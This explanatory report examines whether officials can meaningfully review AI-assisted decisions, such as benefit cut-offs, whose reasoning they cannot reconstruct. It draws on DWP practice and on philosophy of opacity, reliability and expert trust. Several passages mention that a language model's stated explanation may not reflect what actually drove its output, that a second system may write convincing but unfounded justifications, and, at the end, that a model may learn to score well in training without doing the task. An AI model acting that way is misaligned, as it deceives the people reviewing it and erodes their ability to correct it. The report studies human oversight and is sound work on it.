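# Whether humans can meaningfully review AI-assisted decisions whose reasoning they cannot reconstruct

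## What is being reviewed, and what can the reviewer not reconstruct?

Public authorities, hospitals, banks and courts use AI systems to score, recommend or draft decisions that a person then formally makes or approves. This report calls these AI-assisted decisions. A reviewer is the person who can approve, change or overturn such a decision, before or after it takes effect. Lawmakers and institutions rely on reviewers to catch errors and answer for the results. But reviewers often cannot reconstruct a decision, meaning work out step by step how the system got from its inputs to its output. Some critics conclude that the review is then meaningless. Others hold that a person can check a decision well without following how the system reached it, and still others would check the system as a whole instead of individual cases.

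Suppose a benefits official opens a file and sees a recommendation to stop a claimant's monthly payments. A model trained on past claims has given this one a risk score of 87 out of 100, and a language model has added the explanation "regular undeclared earnings". The bank statements show £200 arriving from a private individual on the first of every month. This could be wages, or it could be the claimant's sister repaying a loan, which the scheme's rules do not count as earnings. The official has about eighteen minutes, in which she can read the file, telephone the claimant, and then approve or reject the recommendation. Rejecting it would be an override, a decision that departs from what the system recommended.

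The case is invented, and British practice resembles it only in part. In a written answer of October 2026, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) stated that it does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). It does use a model to score requests for an advance on a first payment of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, and the model refers high-risk requests to an employee. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP's public record of the tool, states that the employee always makes the decision but sees no risk rating and is not told that a model made the referral. *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the department was also testing a model that selects Universal Credit claims for review, again with staff making all decisions.

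### Four objects of review

"Reviewing the decision" can mean checking any of four things. One is the outcome, which is whether this claimant's payments should stop given the facts and the rules. The official might settle that by calling the sister, without looking at the model.

She might instead check the reasons given, by asking whether the claimant has undeclared earnings and whether such earnings would justify stopping the payments. This can give a different result from checking the outcome. If the £200 is a loan repayment but the claimant moved abroad in March and no longer qualifies, the recommendation is right but the stated reason is wrong. If the £200 is wages but falls below the scheme's threshold, the stated reason is true but the payments should continue.

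The procedure is also a separate matter, because the outcome can be correct even if the claimant had no hearing. Reviewing the procedure means checking whether the department used current records, whether it was entitled to the bank data, and whether anyone asked the claimant to explain the deposits.

The last thing to review is the system's record over many cases, meaning how many of its past recommendations to stop payments were wrong and whether the errors fell mostly on one group of people. The official's file has no information about this. System review is a human check of how a system performs over many decisions, while case review is a check of the outcome, reasons or procedure of one decision.

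DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model – Fairness Assessment* (2025) is an example of system review. The department's analysts took the requests the model scored between April 2024 and March 2025 and computed two rates for each group of claimants: how often the model referred a request as high risk, and how often an employee then refused the referred requests. They compared each group with the largest one. Where both rates were high, they took this as a sign that the model was finding real fraud. For some groups the rates did not match. The model referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, but employees refused the referred requests of both at an equivalent rate. It also referred claimants over 44 more often than the comparison group, aged 35 to 44, but employees refused a smaller share of the older claimants' referred requests. The department judged that the model could stay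 in use but decided to retrain it.

No employee could have found this disparity by reviewing referrals, however carefully, because each file covers one claimant and the disparity appears only when groups are compared. But system review still depends on employees' decisions. The DWP counts a referral as correct when an employee refuses the payment, so if employees wrongly refuse one kind of claimant, it counts their mistakes as the model's successes. Hiding the score from employees at least keeps the model from influencing the decisions used to evaluate it.

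### Opacity

The usual vocabulary for what the official lacks comes from the philosophy of computer simulation. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys 2009) defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. Roughly, these are the elements that bear on whether the output is justified. Which elements are relevant depends on the kind of process and sometimes on the person. For example, one mathematician needs a certain step of a proof as part of the justification, while another finds it too trivial to count. Humphreys calls a process essentially opaque to a person if, given their nature, they cannot know all the relevant elements.

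Opacity in this sense is a relation between a process and a person, so the benefits model can be opaque to the official and less so to the engineer who built it. It can also change over time. A single unknown element is enough to make a process opaque, so most office software is opaque to most of the people who use it, yet we don't consider their work worthless for that reason. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, therefore argues for treating opacity as a matter of degree. This is more useful to a reviewer, who needs to know whether the part she is missing matters to the case.

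Humphreys had in mind simulations, whose computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce in practice. People therefore have to evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities, a difficulty he called the anthropocentric predicament. The description also fits language models. Neither users nor engineers can at present survey the steps behind a model's output in real time, as Schliesser (2026) notes in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, and it is not obvious that they could always do so afterwards. In an earlier essay, *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (2026), Schliesser restates Humphreys's idea in a way that fits the official's position, adding that what matters is whether the responsible person can survey the steps in time to act. This kind of opacity may arise because tracing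 the steps, though possible, would take more effort than the answer is worth.

*How the machine thinks*, by the sociologist Jenna Burrell (2016), sorts the opacity Humphreys defines by its source, in systems that classify and rank people or their transactions, such as credit scoring and fraud detection. The three sources are deliberate corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and the characteristics of machine-learning algorithms and the scale at which they operate. The distinction is useful in practice because publishing source code addresses secrecy but will do little when an official cannot read code or when nobody can follow the model.

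Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, objects that much of this literature attributes opacity to human limitations, whether too little skill, poor practice, or human nature itself. He argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning is not caused by these limitations and would not be reduced by removing them. If he is right, there is a limit to what a department can achieve by improving its officials.

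### Five ways to fail at reconstruction

The benefits official faces five obstacles, each with a different remedy. Three are the sources of opacity Burrell identifies, and the fourth is lack of time. The fifth is that the reasoning the official reads may not be the reasoning that produced the recommendation.

The reviewer may have no access to information about how the system works. In its record of the advances model, the DWP withholds the architecture and the description of the development data under the freedom-of-information exemption for law enforcement, presumably because a fraudster who knew what the model flags could avoid it. Disclosure solves this problem, and not all of it has to be public, since an outside body can examine a system on the public's behalf. The IMA, the watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in Britain, discussed the details of the fairness assessment with the DWP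 and drew on assurances from other organisations (IMA, 2026). The public then has to rely on the IMA's word, which rests partly on those assurances.

Access can also bias a reviewer. According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), which combines work from psychology, law, philosophy and computer science, a reviewer who has seen a high risk score tends to notice the information that fits it. The DWP keeps the score from its employees for a related reason, to guard against human bias. Those employees know less about the model than the official in the example, but may judge the claim more independently as a result.

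Lack of expertise is a separate problem. A reviewer may lack technical knowledge or knowledge of the subject being decided. An official who knows no statistics may still understand the benefit rules, and the loan from a sister, better than any engineer. Training helps with both. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that people who see a system's errors in training become better at spotting them on the job, and they expect physicians with long experience of a disease to recognise a wrong automated diagnosis more readily than novices. But training can't take an official beyond what the best-informed people know, and even they can't follow a large model's computation.

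Money can fix a lack of time more directly than it can fix the other failures. If five officials each spend thirty hours a week reviewing and share 500 recommendations, they have eighteen minutes for each one; ten officials would have thirty-six. The extra time would let the official reach the sister by telephone, but it would not help her work through the model's arithmetic.

That arithmetic may be too large for anyone to review. A language model with a billion parameters, small by current standards, performs something like a billion multiplications for every word it produces. A person who checked one per second without sleeping would need almost 32 years to review a single word, and even then she might not understand the result. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who describes a computer that tracks every molecule in a glass of water and would produce a mountain of tape in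 which nobody could recognise turbulence or temperature. Training does not help with this, and disclosure only gives the reviewer a record she cannot interpret. Money can help indirectly, by paying for a simpler model whose steps a person can follow or for research into how the complex one works. Schliesser, answering a reader of the June essay, does not rule out that language models will become easier to audit.

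Finally, the official may follow every step of the stated reasoning even though it is not how the system reached its score. The language model wrote "regular undeclared earnings", but the score may have come from the claimant's postcode and the hour he filed the claim. In the other four failures the official at least knows she is missing something, whereas here she believes she has reconstructed the decision. Asking the system to elaborate may not help because, as Schliesser points out, a language model has no clear view of how it works. Someone with access to the model could change one input at a time, for instance by removing the £200 deposits from the record, and see whether the score changes. This test can expose a false explanation without revealing the true one.

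Money, training and disclosure can therefore do much to reduce secrecy, ignorance and haste. But with any sizeable system, the official still cannot follow the computation or be sure that the stated reasons are the real ones. If proper review required reconstructing the system's reasoning, no one could properly review its output, and the only honest course would be to stop using the system for decisions that need review.

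### How much does the reviewer have to know?

Reconstruction is a demanding requirement, and a definition of good review should not assume it from the start. Review is meaningful if it can change the outcome for reasons that bear on whether the decision is right. An official whose supervisor routinely reverses her rejections does not meet this definition, because nothing she does changes the outcome. Nor does an official who rejects every twentieth recommendation to look diligent, because her reasons have nothing to do with the claimants. An official who approved every recommendation this month may meet it, provided that she checked each claim in a way that could have led her to reject it. Her approval rate alone does not show whether she did. Legal tests of meaningful human involvement differ from this definition.

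Sterz and colleagues give a fuller account of what a reviewer needs. They treat "effective" and "meaningful" oversight as synonyms, hold that its main purpose is to reduce risk, and argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she meets four conditions.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The official has it if her rejection keeps the payments going. She lacks it if the button does nothing or if colleagues ignore her decisions by default. In those cases she has only what the paper calls "pseudo-options".

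A reviewer has self-control if she can choose any course of action open to her and carry it out. She can lose it through exhaustion, or because the job is so dull that a normal person's attention would drift.

A reviewer has fitting intentions if she wants to do what the role is for. An official who dislikes foreigners and uses her overrides against them has enough power and knowledge, but her oversight is still ineffective. Milder conflicts are more common, such as when a reviewer's manager judges her by the number of cases she closes, which gives her a reason to approve.

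The remaining condition is epistemic access, which the paper defines as "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation". The reviewer must know that a risk is present and which action would reduce it. She may be unsure or even ignorant about parts of the situation, so long as she knows enough to achieve what the role requires.

An employer can do much to secure the other three conditions without examining how the model works, by giving the official real authority, tolerable hours and a target that does not reward haste. Opacity affects epistemic access, where the difficulty is deciding how much knowledge is sufficient. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave "sufficient" vague because different settings call for different amounts of knowledge, and they leave open how much effectiveness a given setting requires. The first item on their list of what an overseer typically needs is a sufficient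 understanding of what the system is doing. Read strictly, this means the official must know how the model weighed the deposits; read more loosely, it means she need only know what the model is for, where it tends to go wrong, and how to find out whether this claimant has a job.

How much the looser reading helps the official depends on the recommendation. If the system flags undeclared earnings, a payslip or a call to the sister may settle the matter, and the official hardly needs to know how the model works. If it recommends stopping payments because the claim resembles earlier fraudulent ones, there may be no document to ask for and nobody to call. She then has only the score, the file, and whatever she knows about how often such scores are right.

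## Must a reviewer follow the reasoning to judge the decision?

An official who has only a score, a file and a rough idea of how often such scores are right may seem unable to review anything. A sceptic can argue for this in four steps:

1. To judge a recommendation, a reviewer needs grounds for accepting or rejecting it besides the fact that the system made it.
2. She can get such grounds only by following the reasoning that produced the recommendation.
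3. She cannot follow that reasoning.
4. So she can only ratify the recommendation, which means approving it because the system made it.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. Overriding the system would not help the official either, because if she has no grounds for approving its output, she also has none for rejecting it.

Some scholars hold views close to this. In *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, Hatherley (2025) lists several common worries about opaque systems, including the claim that users cannot be justified in accepting outputs whose reasoning they cannot understand. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) describes and disputes the philosopher Inkeri Koskinen's similar view about science, that colleagues cannot rationally trust a researcher who classifies data with AI unless someone can explain, on request, the criteria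 for individual classifications.

The first premise is hard to deny if review means changing outcomes for reasons that bear on whether they are right. But it is less strict than it seems. If auditors investigate a thousand past recommendations and find 800 correct, their finding is independent evidence about the system, and an official who relies on it is doing more than trusting the system's recommendation. A stricter sceptic would demand grounds specific to this claimant.

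The third premise is true of large models but not of some small ones. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2026), in *Critical Engagement*, cite the Score for Emergency Risk Prediction, a medical model that gives very good results and that its users can interpret. A department can therefore sometimes make the premise false by choosing a simpler model. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, support using simpler models for critical decisions but doubt that they can replace complex ones for images, genetic data or health records.

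The second premise is the weakest. By calling the claimant's sister, an official can find grounds for rejecting the recommendation without learning anything about the model. Peters adds that human minds are opaque too, so a rule against relying on reasoning nobody can inspect would disqualify every scientist. The sceptic can limit the argument to cases in which there is nobody to call. The official then has to find grounds in either the system's reliability or the merits of the decision itself.

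### Reliability as a ground

Reliabilism is the view that whether a belief is justified depends on the reliability of the process that produced it. A person who reads the time from a reliable clock can be justified in believing it without knowing how clocks work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* traces the view's most widely discussed form to a 1979 essay by Alvin Goldman. Durán and Formanek's *Grounds for trust* (2018) applied the idea to computer simulations under the name computational reliabilism. Durán's *Beyond transparency* (2025) extended it to algorithms in science more broadly, with an emphasis on machine learning.

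Durán contrasts two definitions of justification. If justification comes from transparency, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output when someone has shown how the algorithm reached it and she has reason to think it really was reached that way. Under computational reliabilism, she is justified if and only if a reliable algorithm produced the output. A reliable algorithm produces true outputs most of the time, where "true" means adequate for the purpose. Durán treats reliability as a propensity, meaning what the algorithm would usually do over an appropriate range of cases, so a lucky run of correct answers is not enough.

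Nobody can observe a propensity directly, so Durán proposes three types of reliability indicator. The first is technical performance, which includes accuracy, error rates, data handling and tolerance of changed conditions. For the benefits model, a department would want to know how often it errs on claims that were not in its training data. The second type, computer-based scientific practice, concerns how well the algorithm incorporates experts' knowledge of the field. A model that treats every deposit as earnings does badly on this indicator, because the scheme's rules exclude loan repayments. Durán calls the third type the social construction of reliability, meaning debate, testing and replication among the people who have to accept or reject the outputs. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes these as practices that make reliability "contestable,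 auditable, and corrigible over time".

Durán's main example of why accuracy is not enough is a neural network that two computer scientists, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, built in 2016. They trained it on more than 1,850 identity photographs to sort faces into criminal and non-criminal. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence that the first result was not caused by overfitting. Durán still considers the network unreliable because who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the network had no connection to established knowledge about either. He adds that the facial measurements that produced a label cannot also justify believing it. But seeing those measurements could give a reviewer good reason to disbelieve the label, and Durán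 concedes in a footnote that a defender of transparency might argue along these lines.

A prediction can also be accurate and still mislead the person who uses it. Durán discusses a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. The rating was statistically correct, but physicians wrongly assumed that the model was comparing patients who received the same care.

Suppose the benefits model does well on all three types of indicator. The official then has a good reason to believe its recommendations, but the reason is the same for each one. If she has nothing else to go on, she will approve them all. Her approvals may be justified, but they are still ratification, because nothing in any file could have led her to reject the recommendation. Computational reliabilism can justify her belief in an output, but to review outputs she also has to know which ones to doubt.

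When a system's reliability varies in known ways, this can help a reviewer decide which cases to examine more closely. Durán accepts that an algorithm may be reliable in one setting and not in another. His example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local clinicians' best diagnosis. Buijsman, in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, considers AI systems that are typically reliable over a substantial local range but unreliable over all possible inputs, and argues against measuring reliability over every possible input. If auditors have found that the benefits model does badly with self-employed claimants, the official has a reason to examine those files more closely. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity* allows for this because it treats reliability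 as a source of defeasible reasons, which further evidence can outweigh.

A good record can also go out of date. Hatherley describes a doctor who enters identical information about two patients, one before and one after a software update, and receives different diagnoses. A record that auditors compiled before the update may not describe the new version, which is not necessarily more accurate.

Averages also hide rare disasters. Humphreys has argued that egregious errors affect an algorithm's reliability however rarely they occur, and *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán 2025) defends reliabilism against this challenge. Whoever is right about what "reliable" means, an official needs to be able to spot the one recommendation in five hundred that would cut off a claimant in intensive care, and she cannot identify it from a low error rate.

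### Which record applies to this claimant?

Judging one recommendation by the system's reliability raises a deeper difficulty. Suppose the department fully investigated 1,000 past recommendations to stop payments, all with scores between 80 and 90. The claimant with the £200 deposits has a score of 87 and belongs to every group in the table, which uses invented numbers.

| Past recommendations | Number | Correct | Share correct |
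|---|---|---|---|
| All with scores between 80 and 90 | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |
| Of these, a private individual made regular deposits | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| Of these, every deposit was identical and arrived on the first of the month | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| Of these, the claimant had failed to declare earnings before | 4 | 3 | 75% |

The chance that the recommendation about him is right could be 80%, 50%, 30% or 75%, because he belongs to several groups and each figure is correct for one of them. This is the reference-class problem. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) quotes Hans Reichenbach's standard statement of it from 1949, which says that to find the probability of an individual event, we must first place it in a class, and that different classes give different probabilities.

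A common proposal is to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics, which in the example might be the group of 40. This requires someone to decide that 40 cases are enough and four are not, and that the dates of the deposits matter but the claimant's age does not. Sorting by age would have produced different rows. In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, Hu (2024) considers a related proposal, to pick the narrowest class that contains all the relevant information, and thinks it is at best a partial heuristic. She also cites the philosopher Alan Hájek, who found the problem in every major interpretation of probability and thought the prospects for a theory of the right classes "dim".

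Hu shows that departments cannot avoid this problem in individual cases by calibrating their scores. Scores are calibrated if, for example, 80% of the people given an 80% risk turn out to have the predicted outcome. In her invented example, a score of 8 corresponds to an 80% risk within each racial group and each age group, but not within each sex. Emily, a white 20-year-old woman, has a score of 8, which means a risk of 80% if she is classed by race or by age, 67.5% if by sex, and 70% if by all three together. Calibrating the model for more groups reduces these discrepancies but does not remove them. Only a perfect predictor could be calibrated for every group, because the people a model was wrong about also form a group.

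A different model may give a different answer. Stern (2010), in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, reviews medical methods that are all valid for populations but assign very different risks to the same patient. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, make the same point about machine learning models, which can fit the data equally well on a large collection of reference classes and still disagree widely about individuals.

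*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* argues, by contrast, that the reference-class problem is not really a problem. It holds that people construct probabilities with models, and that the metaphysical puzzle arises only for theories that claim each event has a unique true probability. This may be right as philosophy, and if so, the official does not have to search for the claimant's one true risk. But she still has to decide whether to treat him as an 80% case or a 30% case, and the score gives her no basis for choosing between them.

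The record is still useful, though the problem limits what it can show. The drop from 80% to 30% shows the official that the model tends to go wrong on regular identical deposits, so she knows to ask about them. If the sister produces a loan agreement and matching bank transfers, the choice between rows hardly matters any more. The objection is most serious when the official cannot make further enquiries.

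Some reference classes are also objectionable even when the statistics are good. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (2024) treats race-based reference classes as a source of stereotyping. In its example, a woman at a club inferred a man's role from the race of the club's attendants, when she could have checked whether he was wearing a uniform or dinner dress.

### Reasons that produce a decision and reasons that justify it

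A reviewer can also ignore the odds and ask what would make this decision right. Babic and colleagues base their account of review on this question, using a distinction from the philosophy of action. A motivating reason moves someone to act, while a normative reason counts in favour of the act. In their example, John gives blood because he suspects he has a blood-borne disease and knows the transfusion service will test for it. This motivating reason explains what he did but does not justify it, because he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting anyone else at risk.

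In a computer system, the counterpart of a motivating reason is whatever produced the output, such as the claimant's postcode. Normative reasons are facts about the claimant and the rules, such as earnings above the threshold. Babic and colleagues hold that people who question an algorithmic decision should ask for normative reasons. They also hold that a reliable model deserves trust if people can justify its decisions, even if nobody can explain how it works.

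They compare this with appeals in American federal courts. An appeals judge usually accepts the trial court's findings of fact and checks whether the trial judge made legal errors and gave sound reasons. She may suspect that a trial judge who used to be a prosecutor favours the police, but she reviews the reasons in his written opinion and does not try to establish his actual motives.

In their example of a failed justification, an algorithm ranks patients waiting for kidneys. It puts all 50 white patients, who are in their fifties and in poor health, ahead of all 50 Black patients, who are in their twenties and in good health. A reviewer can see that this ranking is hard to defend by comparing the patients' needs and prospects, without knowing how the algorithm works.

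This approach undermines the sceptic's second premise more thoroughly than reliabilism does, because it gives the official grounds that concern the claimant himself. It also makes a false explanation less dangerous. The official can treat "regular undeclared earnings" as an allegation and look for a payslip. If she finds one, and the wages exceed the threshold, she has sufficient reason to stop the payments, however the model reached its score. She could not have determined whether he has a job by learning that the score really came from his postcode.

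The approach is also useful when the model finds only that a claim resembles earlier fraudulent ones. If the rules allow the department to stop payments only for specified facts, such as undeclared earnings, resemblance is not enough. It may justify an enquiry, but an official who can find nothing more should reject the recommendation, and she can conclude this from the rules alone. Where the rules permit a decision based on risk, as they may for a loan or an advance payment, the probability is part of the justification, and the reference-class problem applies again.

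Babic and colleagues want people to write the justification, because they doubt that machines can decide between competing values. Anantharaman Muralidharan and colleagues imagine a second AI system that writes plausible justifications for the first one's recommendations, whether or not they match how the first one worked. Lim and colleagues compare such a system to a skilled rhetorician whom a doctor hires to defend all her decisions. If he can argue convincingly for anything, a convincing argument from him is no evidence that the decision is right. The benefits official is safer when she can check the facts in the justification than when she can only judge whether it sounds reasonable.

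### When the wrong lies in the route

The strongest reply to the justifiability view is that some wrongs lie in how an institution reached a decision. Suppose a model raises the scores of claimants from one ethnic minority, so that it flags those with undeclared earnings but passes over other claimants with the same earnings. The official finds a payslip in every file she receives and stops the payments. Each decision is correct on the facts and has a good normative reason. Yet the department is enforcing its rule against only one group, and no one could tell this from the justification for any single decision.

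Babic and colleagues concede much of what this reply depends on. They accept in a footnote that evidence of a bribe would matter to an appeals judge, even though a bribe is a motivating reason and the judgment under appeal might be sound. They allow that a society may insist that ethnicity never be used in deciding who gets a kidney, regardless of the consequences. They also say that a justification may rest on the process, the outcomes or both. But if ethnicity must never be used, someone has to find out whether it was, which is a question about what produced the output.

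Their example of an influenza outbreak supports the same conclusion. A hospital decides to treat the sickest patients first, and Black patients are four times as likely as white patients to be refused treatment. The policy may still be justified if the white patients really are sicker, but it may not be if the hospital's method misses illness in Black patients. The refusals would be the same in either case, so a reviewer has to learn something about how the process works before she can say whether the outcome is justified.

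A defender of justifiability could answer that the official makes the decision and that her reason is the payslip, whatever prompted her to look. This answer is persuasive if she would have examined the claim anyway. It fails when the model selects which claims reach her, because the discrimination then happens before she opens a file.

Reading the model's reasoning would rarely expose discrimination. A model without access to ethnicity can produce much the same result using names and postcodes, and the reasoning in one file does not show how the model treated other people. The DWP's analysts found disparities by comparing groups of claimants, without tracing the computation in any single case. But a claimant cannot learn from a group comparison whether his ethnicity affected his own case. To find out, someone with access to the model would have to rerun his case with a different name and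 postcode.

So the claim that review needs only normative reasons is too strong. But the sceptic's second premise still fails, because a reviewer can find out whether one forbidden factor made a difference without following everything else the model did.

### What a reviewer gains from seeing the reasoning

Even if a reviewer doesn't need the system's reasoning, it may help her review better. Lim and colleagues argue this for medicine. They call a system transparent to a practitioner if it is practical for her, given her training and resources, to know the relevant elements of its process. Transparency allows what they call critical engagement, in which she examines the system's reasons, considers how they bear on her own, then decides whether to change her mind.

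In their main example, a doctor favours one treatment and the model recommends another. She sees that the model gave weight to the patient's ethnicity, investigates, and finds an association with a genetic disposition that she had overlooked. She changes her mind for a reason she understands. In another case, she might find that the model had made a rare mistake about ethnicity and reject its advice. In a benefits decision, giving weight to ethnicity might have been grounds for complaint, so a reviewer may need to know both which factors counted and why.

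The same doctor faces a dilemma when the model is opaque. If the model is more accurate than human practitioners and she keeps to her own plan, she knowingly chooses the treatment with the worse expected outcome. If she defers, she abandons her judgment without learning what was wrong with it, which Lim and colleagues regard as a loss of integrity. They quote the philosophers Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel, who write that such a disagreement "is not resolved but merely decided in favour of one side".

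Lim and colleagues also argue that a transparent model has an advantage over a justification written afterwards, because the model's reasoning has proved accurate on many cases, while nobody has tested whether the justification would predict anything. They mention a model of outcomes after cardiac arrest in which the level of creatinine in the blood mattered for one group of patients. Researchers then included creatinine in a new score for deciding who should receive a form of life support.

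Accurate models often rely on factors that make no sense to the user. Lim and colleagues discuss a case, taken from Muralidharan's group, in which a model recommends palliative care partly because the patient, Hal, plays badminton. They suggest that badminton might stand for an active life, and that his doctor could use it to start a conversation about what he values. The conversation might well help Hal, but the doctor's interpretation is a story made up after the fact, and she has no more evidence for it than she would have for the rhetorician's story. Seeing a factor helps a reviewer when she can check it or connect it with something she already knows.

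Lim and colleagues claim only that transparency is one reason among others, to be weighed against any loss of accuracy or speed, and they expect it to matter less in emergencies. They limit the argument to medicine, but it extends naturally to the benefits official. If she could see that the score rose because the deposits stopped for the two weeks in August when the claimant's former employer closes, she would have a lead that the phrase "regular undeclared earnings" does not give her. Whether explanations improve reviewers' decisions in practice is an experimental question.

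### What each kind of review requires

How much of the reasoning a reviewer needs depends on what she is reviewing. To check an outcome, she needs the facts and the rules. The model's reasoning may suggest where to look, but a payslip is equally good evidence of income whether or not she has seen that reasoning. When the outcome depends on a prediction she cannot check, she needs the system's record on similar cases and a defensible view of which cases are similar, and she would not get either by following the computation.

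A reviewer can assess the stated reasons as claims about the claimant, which again requires only the facts and the rules. But if the department says the system flagged him for those reasons, someone has to test that against the system, and an official who has only the file cannot do so.

The official can also check some parts of the procedure without knowing anything about the model, such as whether the records were current and whether anyone heard the claimant's side. But she cannot tell from the file whether ethnicity affected the recommendation. Finding that out requires access to the model or to many decisions at once, so a department that wants to know must give the task to someone with that access.

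To review the system's record, analysts need many cases whose correct outcomes are known independently. They can use these cases to measure errors and disparities without looking inside the model. But to explain a disparity or decide whether it is a fault, they will often need to know which factors produced it.

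## How do people review experts whose reasoning they cannot repeat?

A judge may have to rule on a nuclear regulator's safety analysis, and a patient may have to choose between two surgeons, even though the judge and the patient could not repeat the experts' reasoning. The benefits official is in a similar position with the model. Philosophers have asked when it is rational to rely on such experts, and courts have developed rules for reviewing expert decisions that judges could not have made themselves.

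Much of the philosophical discussion goes back to Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). Hardwig argues that a layperson who has no evidence for a claim can still believe it rationally if she has good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe it. This is true even if she could not carry out the expert's inquiry, assess the evidence or understand it. In his view, her reasons concern the expert and are not evidence for the claim itself. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* disputes this view.

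Experts rely on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics article with 99 authors and says many authors of such an article will not know how their colleagues arrived at a given number.

His conclusion leaves little room for review. A layperson may raise objections, but only people with the expert's competence can tell whether an objection is good, so she must leave that judgment to them. She can refuse to defer only if she doubts the expert's honesty or independence, for instance because he has a stake in the answer or is covering for his peers. On this view, if the benefits model were a genuine expert, the official would not be entitled to override it on the merits.

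But Hardwig's argument covers only inquiries that a layperson cannot competently carry out. The official can ask for a payslip and phone the sister, so the argument gives her no reason to defer on whether the claimant has a job. The argument is stronger when the model predicts fraud from patterns in a million past claims. Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, adapts Hardwig's conditions to opaque AI. Where a decision could seriously affect people's welfare, she would consider an opaque system only if neither people nor transparent models have done the task on that scale, no transparent model practically could, and nobody can explain the opaque one in the time available. She accepts that many systems already in use may fail the first condition.

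### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thinks a layperson's trust need not be as blind as Hardwig suggests. A novice who cannot judge an expert's reasons may still have her own reasons to think that one expert knows more than another. Goldman lists five sources of evidence: the arguments the experts offer, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by "meta-experts" who can judge expertise, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. His novice is choosing between two rival experts. The official usually has only one system to assess, but she can look for the same evidence about it.

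**Arguments.** Goldman calls a statement esoteric if a novice cannot determine whether it is true, and exoteric if she can. Most of an expert's premises are esoteric, so the novice has to judge the argument by how the expert conducts it. If one expert rebuts every objection and her rival rebuts none, the first probably knows more, even though the novice cannot assess the rebuttals. Goldman treats quick and smooth answers as a much weaker sign, because coached witnesses give them too. With a language model they are hardly a sign at all, since it writes fluently whether it is right or wrong. The official can still check the model's exoteric statements, for example by comparing the statement that £200 arrived on the first of every month with the bank records.

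A second system's recommendation to stop the payments should reassure the official only if that system is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when it is wrong. Goldman illustrates this with a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A follower's agreement adds no evidence that the guru is right, because the follower would have agreed even if the guru were wrong.

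In an invented example, one claimant in five has undeclared earnings, and the model flags 80% of those claimants and 20% of the others. A flag is then four times as likely for a claimant with undeclared earnings, so it multiplies the odds by four, from 1:4 to 1:1. The evidence a second system adds depends on how it treats the claims the first has already flagged.

| Second system | Agrees when the first is right | Agrees when the first is wrong | Multiplies the odds by | Resulting chance of undeclared earnings |
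|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 50% |
| Exact copy of the first | 100% | 100% | 1 | 50% |
| Trained on much the same data | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 60% |
| Independent and equally accurate | 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% |

A hundred copies would still leave the figure at 50%. Ross suggests building several opaque models with different architectures and training data and checking whether they agree, but she doubts that enough variety exists yet. Two models trained on the same department's past decisions may both repeat its mistakes.

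Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. The principle may fail for human followers, since someone who chose a leader for good reasons may give the novice some evidence by following him. This reason for doubt does not apply to a second copy of a model, because it did not choose the first.

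The same calculation applies to the official. If she approves 95% of the correct recommendations and 95% of the wrong ones, her approval adds no evidence to the model's output. The same would be true if both figures were 40%, even though she would then override the model most of the time. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector, which is a fairly exact description of a reviewer who signs without checking.

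**Meta-experts.** Laypeople rely heavily on degrees and licences, which experts award to other experts. Hardwig points out that this extends laypeople's dependence on experts without ending it. Ross thinks institutions could certify AI systems in a similar way, and mentions that the standards bodies IEEE and ISO are working on it. But she notes that people trust medical boards because their judgments have held up over a long time, whereas AI has a "short and checkered past". She tentatively suggests measuring a model's history in training epochs instead of years. However, an epoch is one pass through the training data, so counting epochs measures how long a model has practised without testing whether its certifiers chose well.

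**Interests and biases.** Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of studies funded by nonprofit organisations and 5% of those funded by drug companies. The people who built a benefits model, sold it and set its threshold have salaries and reputations to protect, even though the model itself does not. A department under pressure to cut spending may also prefer a model that flags too many claims. The official should therefore ask who produced the accuracy figures. A model can also learn a skewed aim that nobody intended, such as scoring well in training without doing the task properly.

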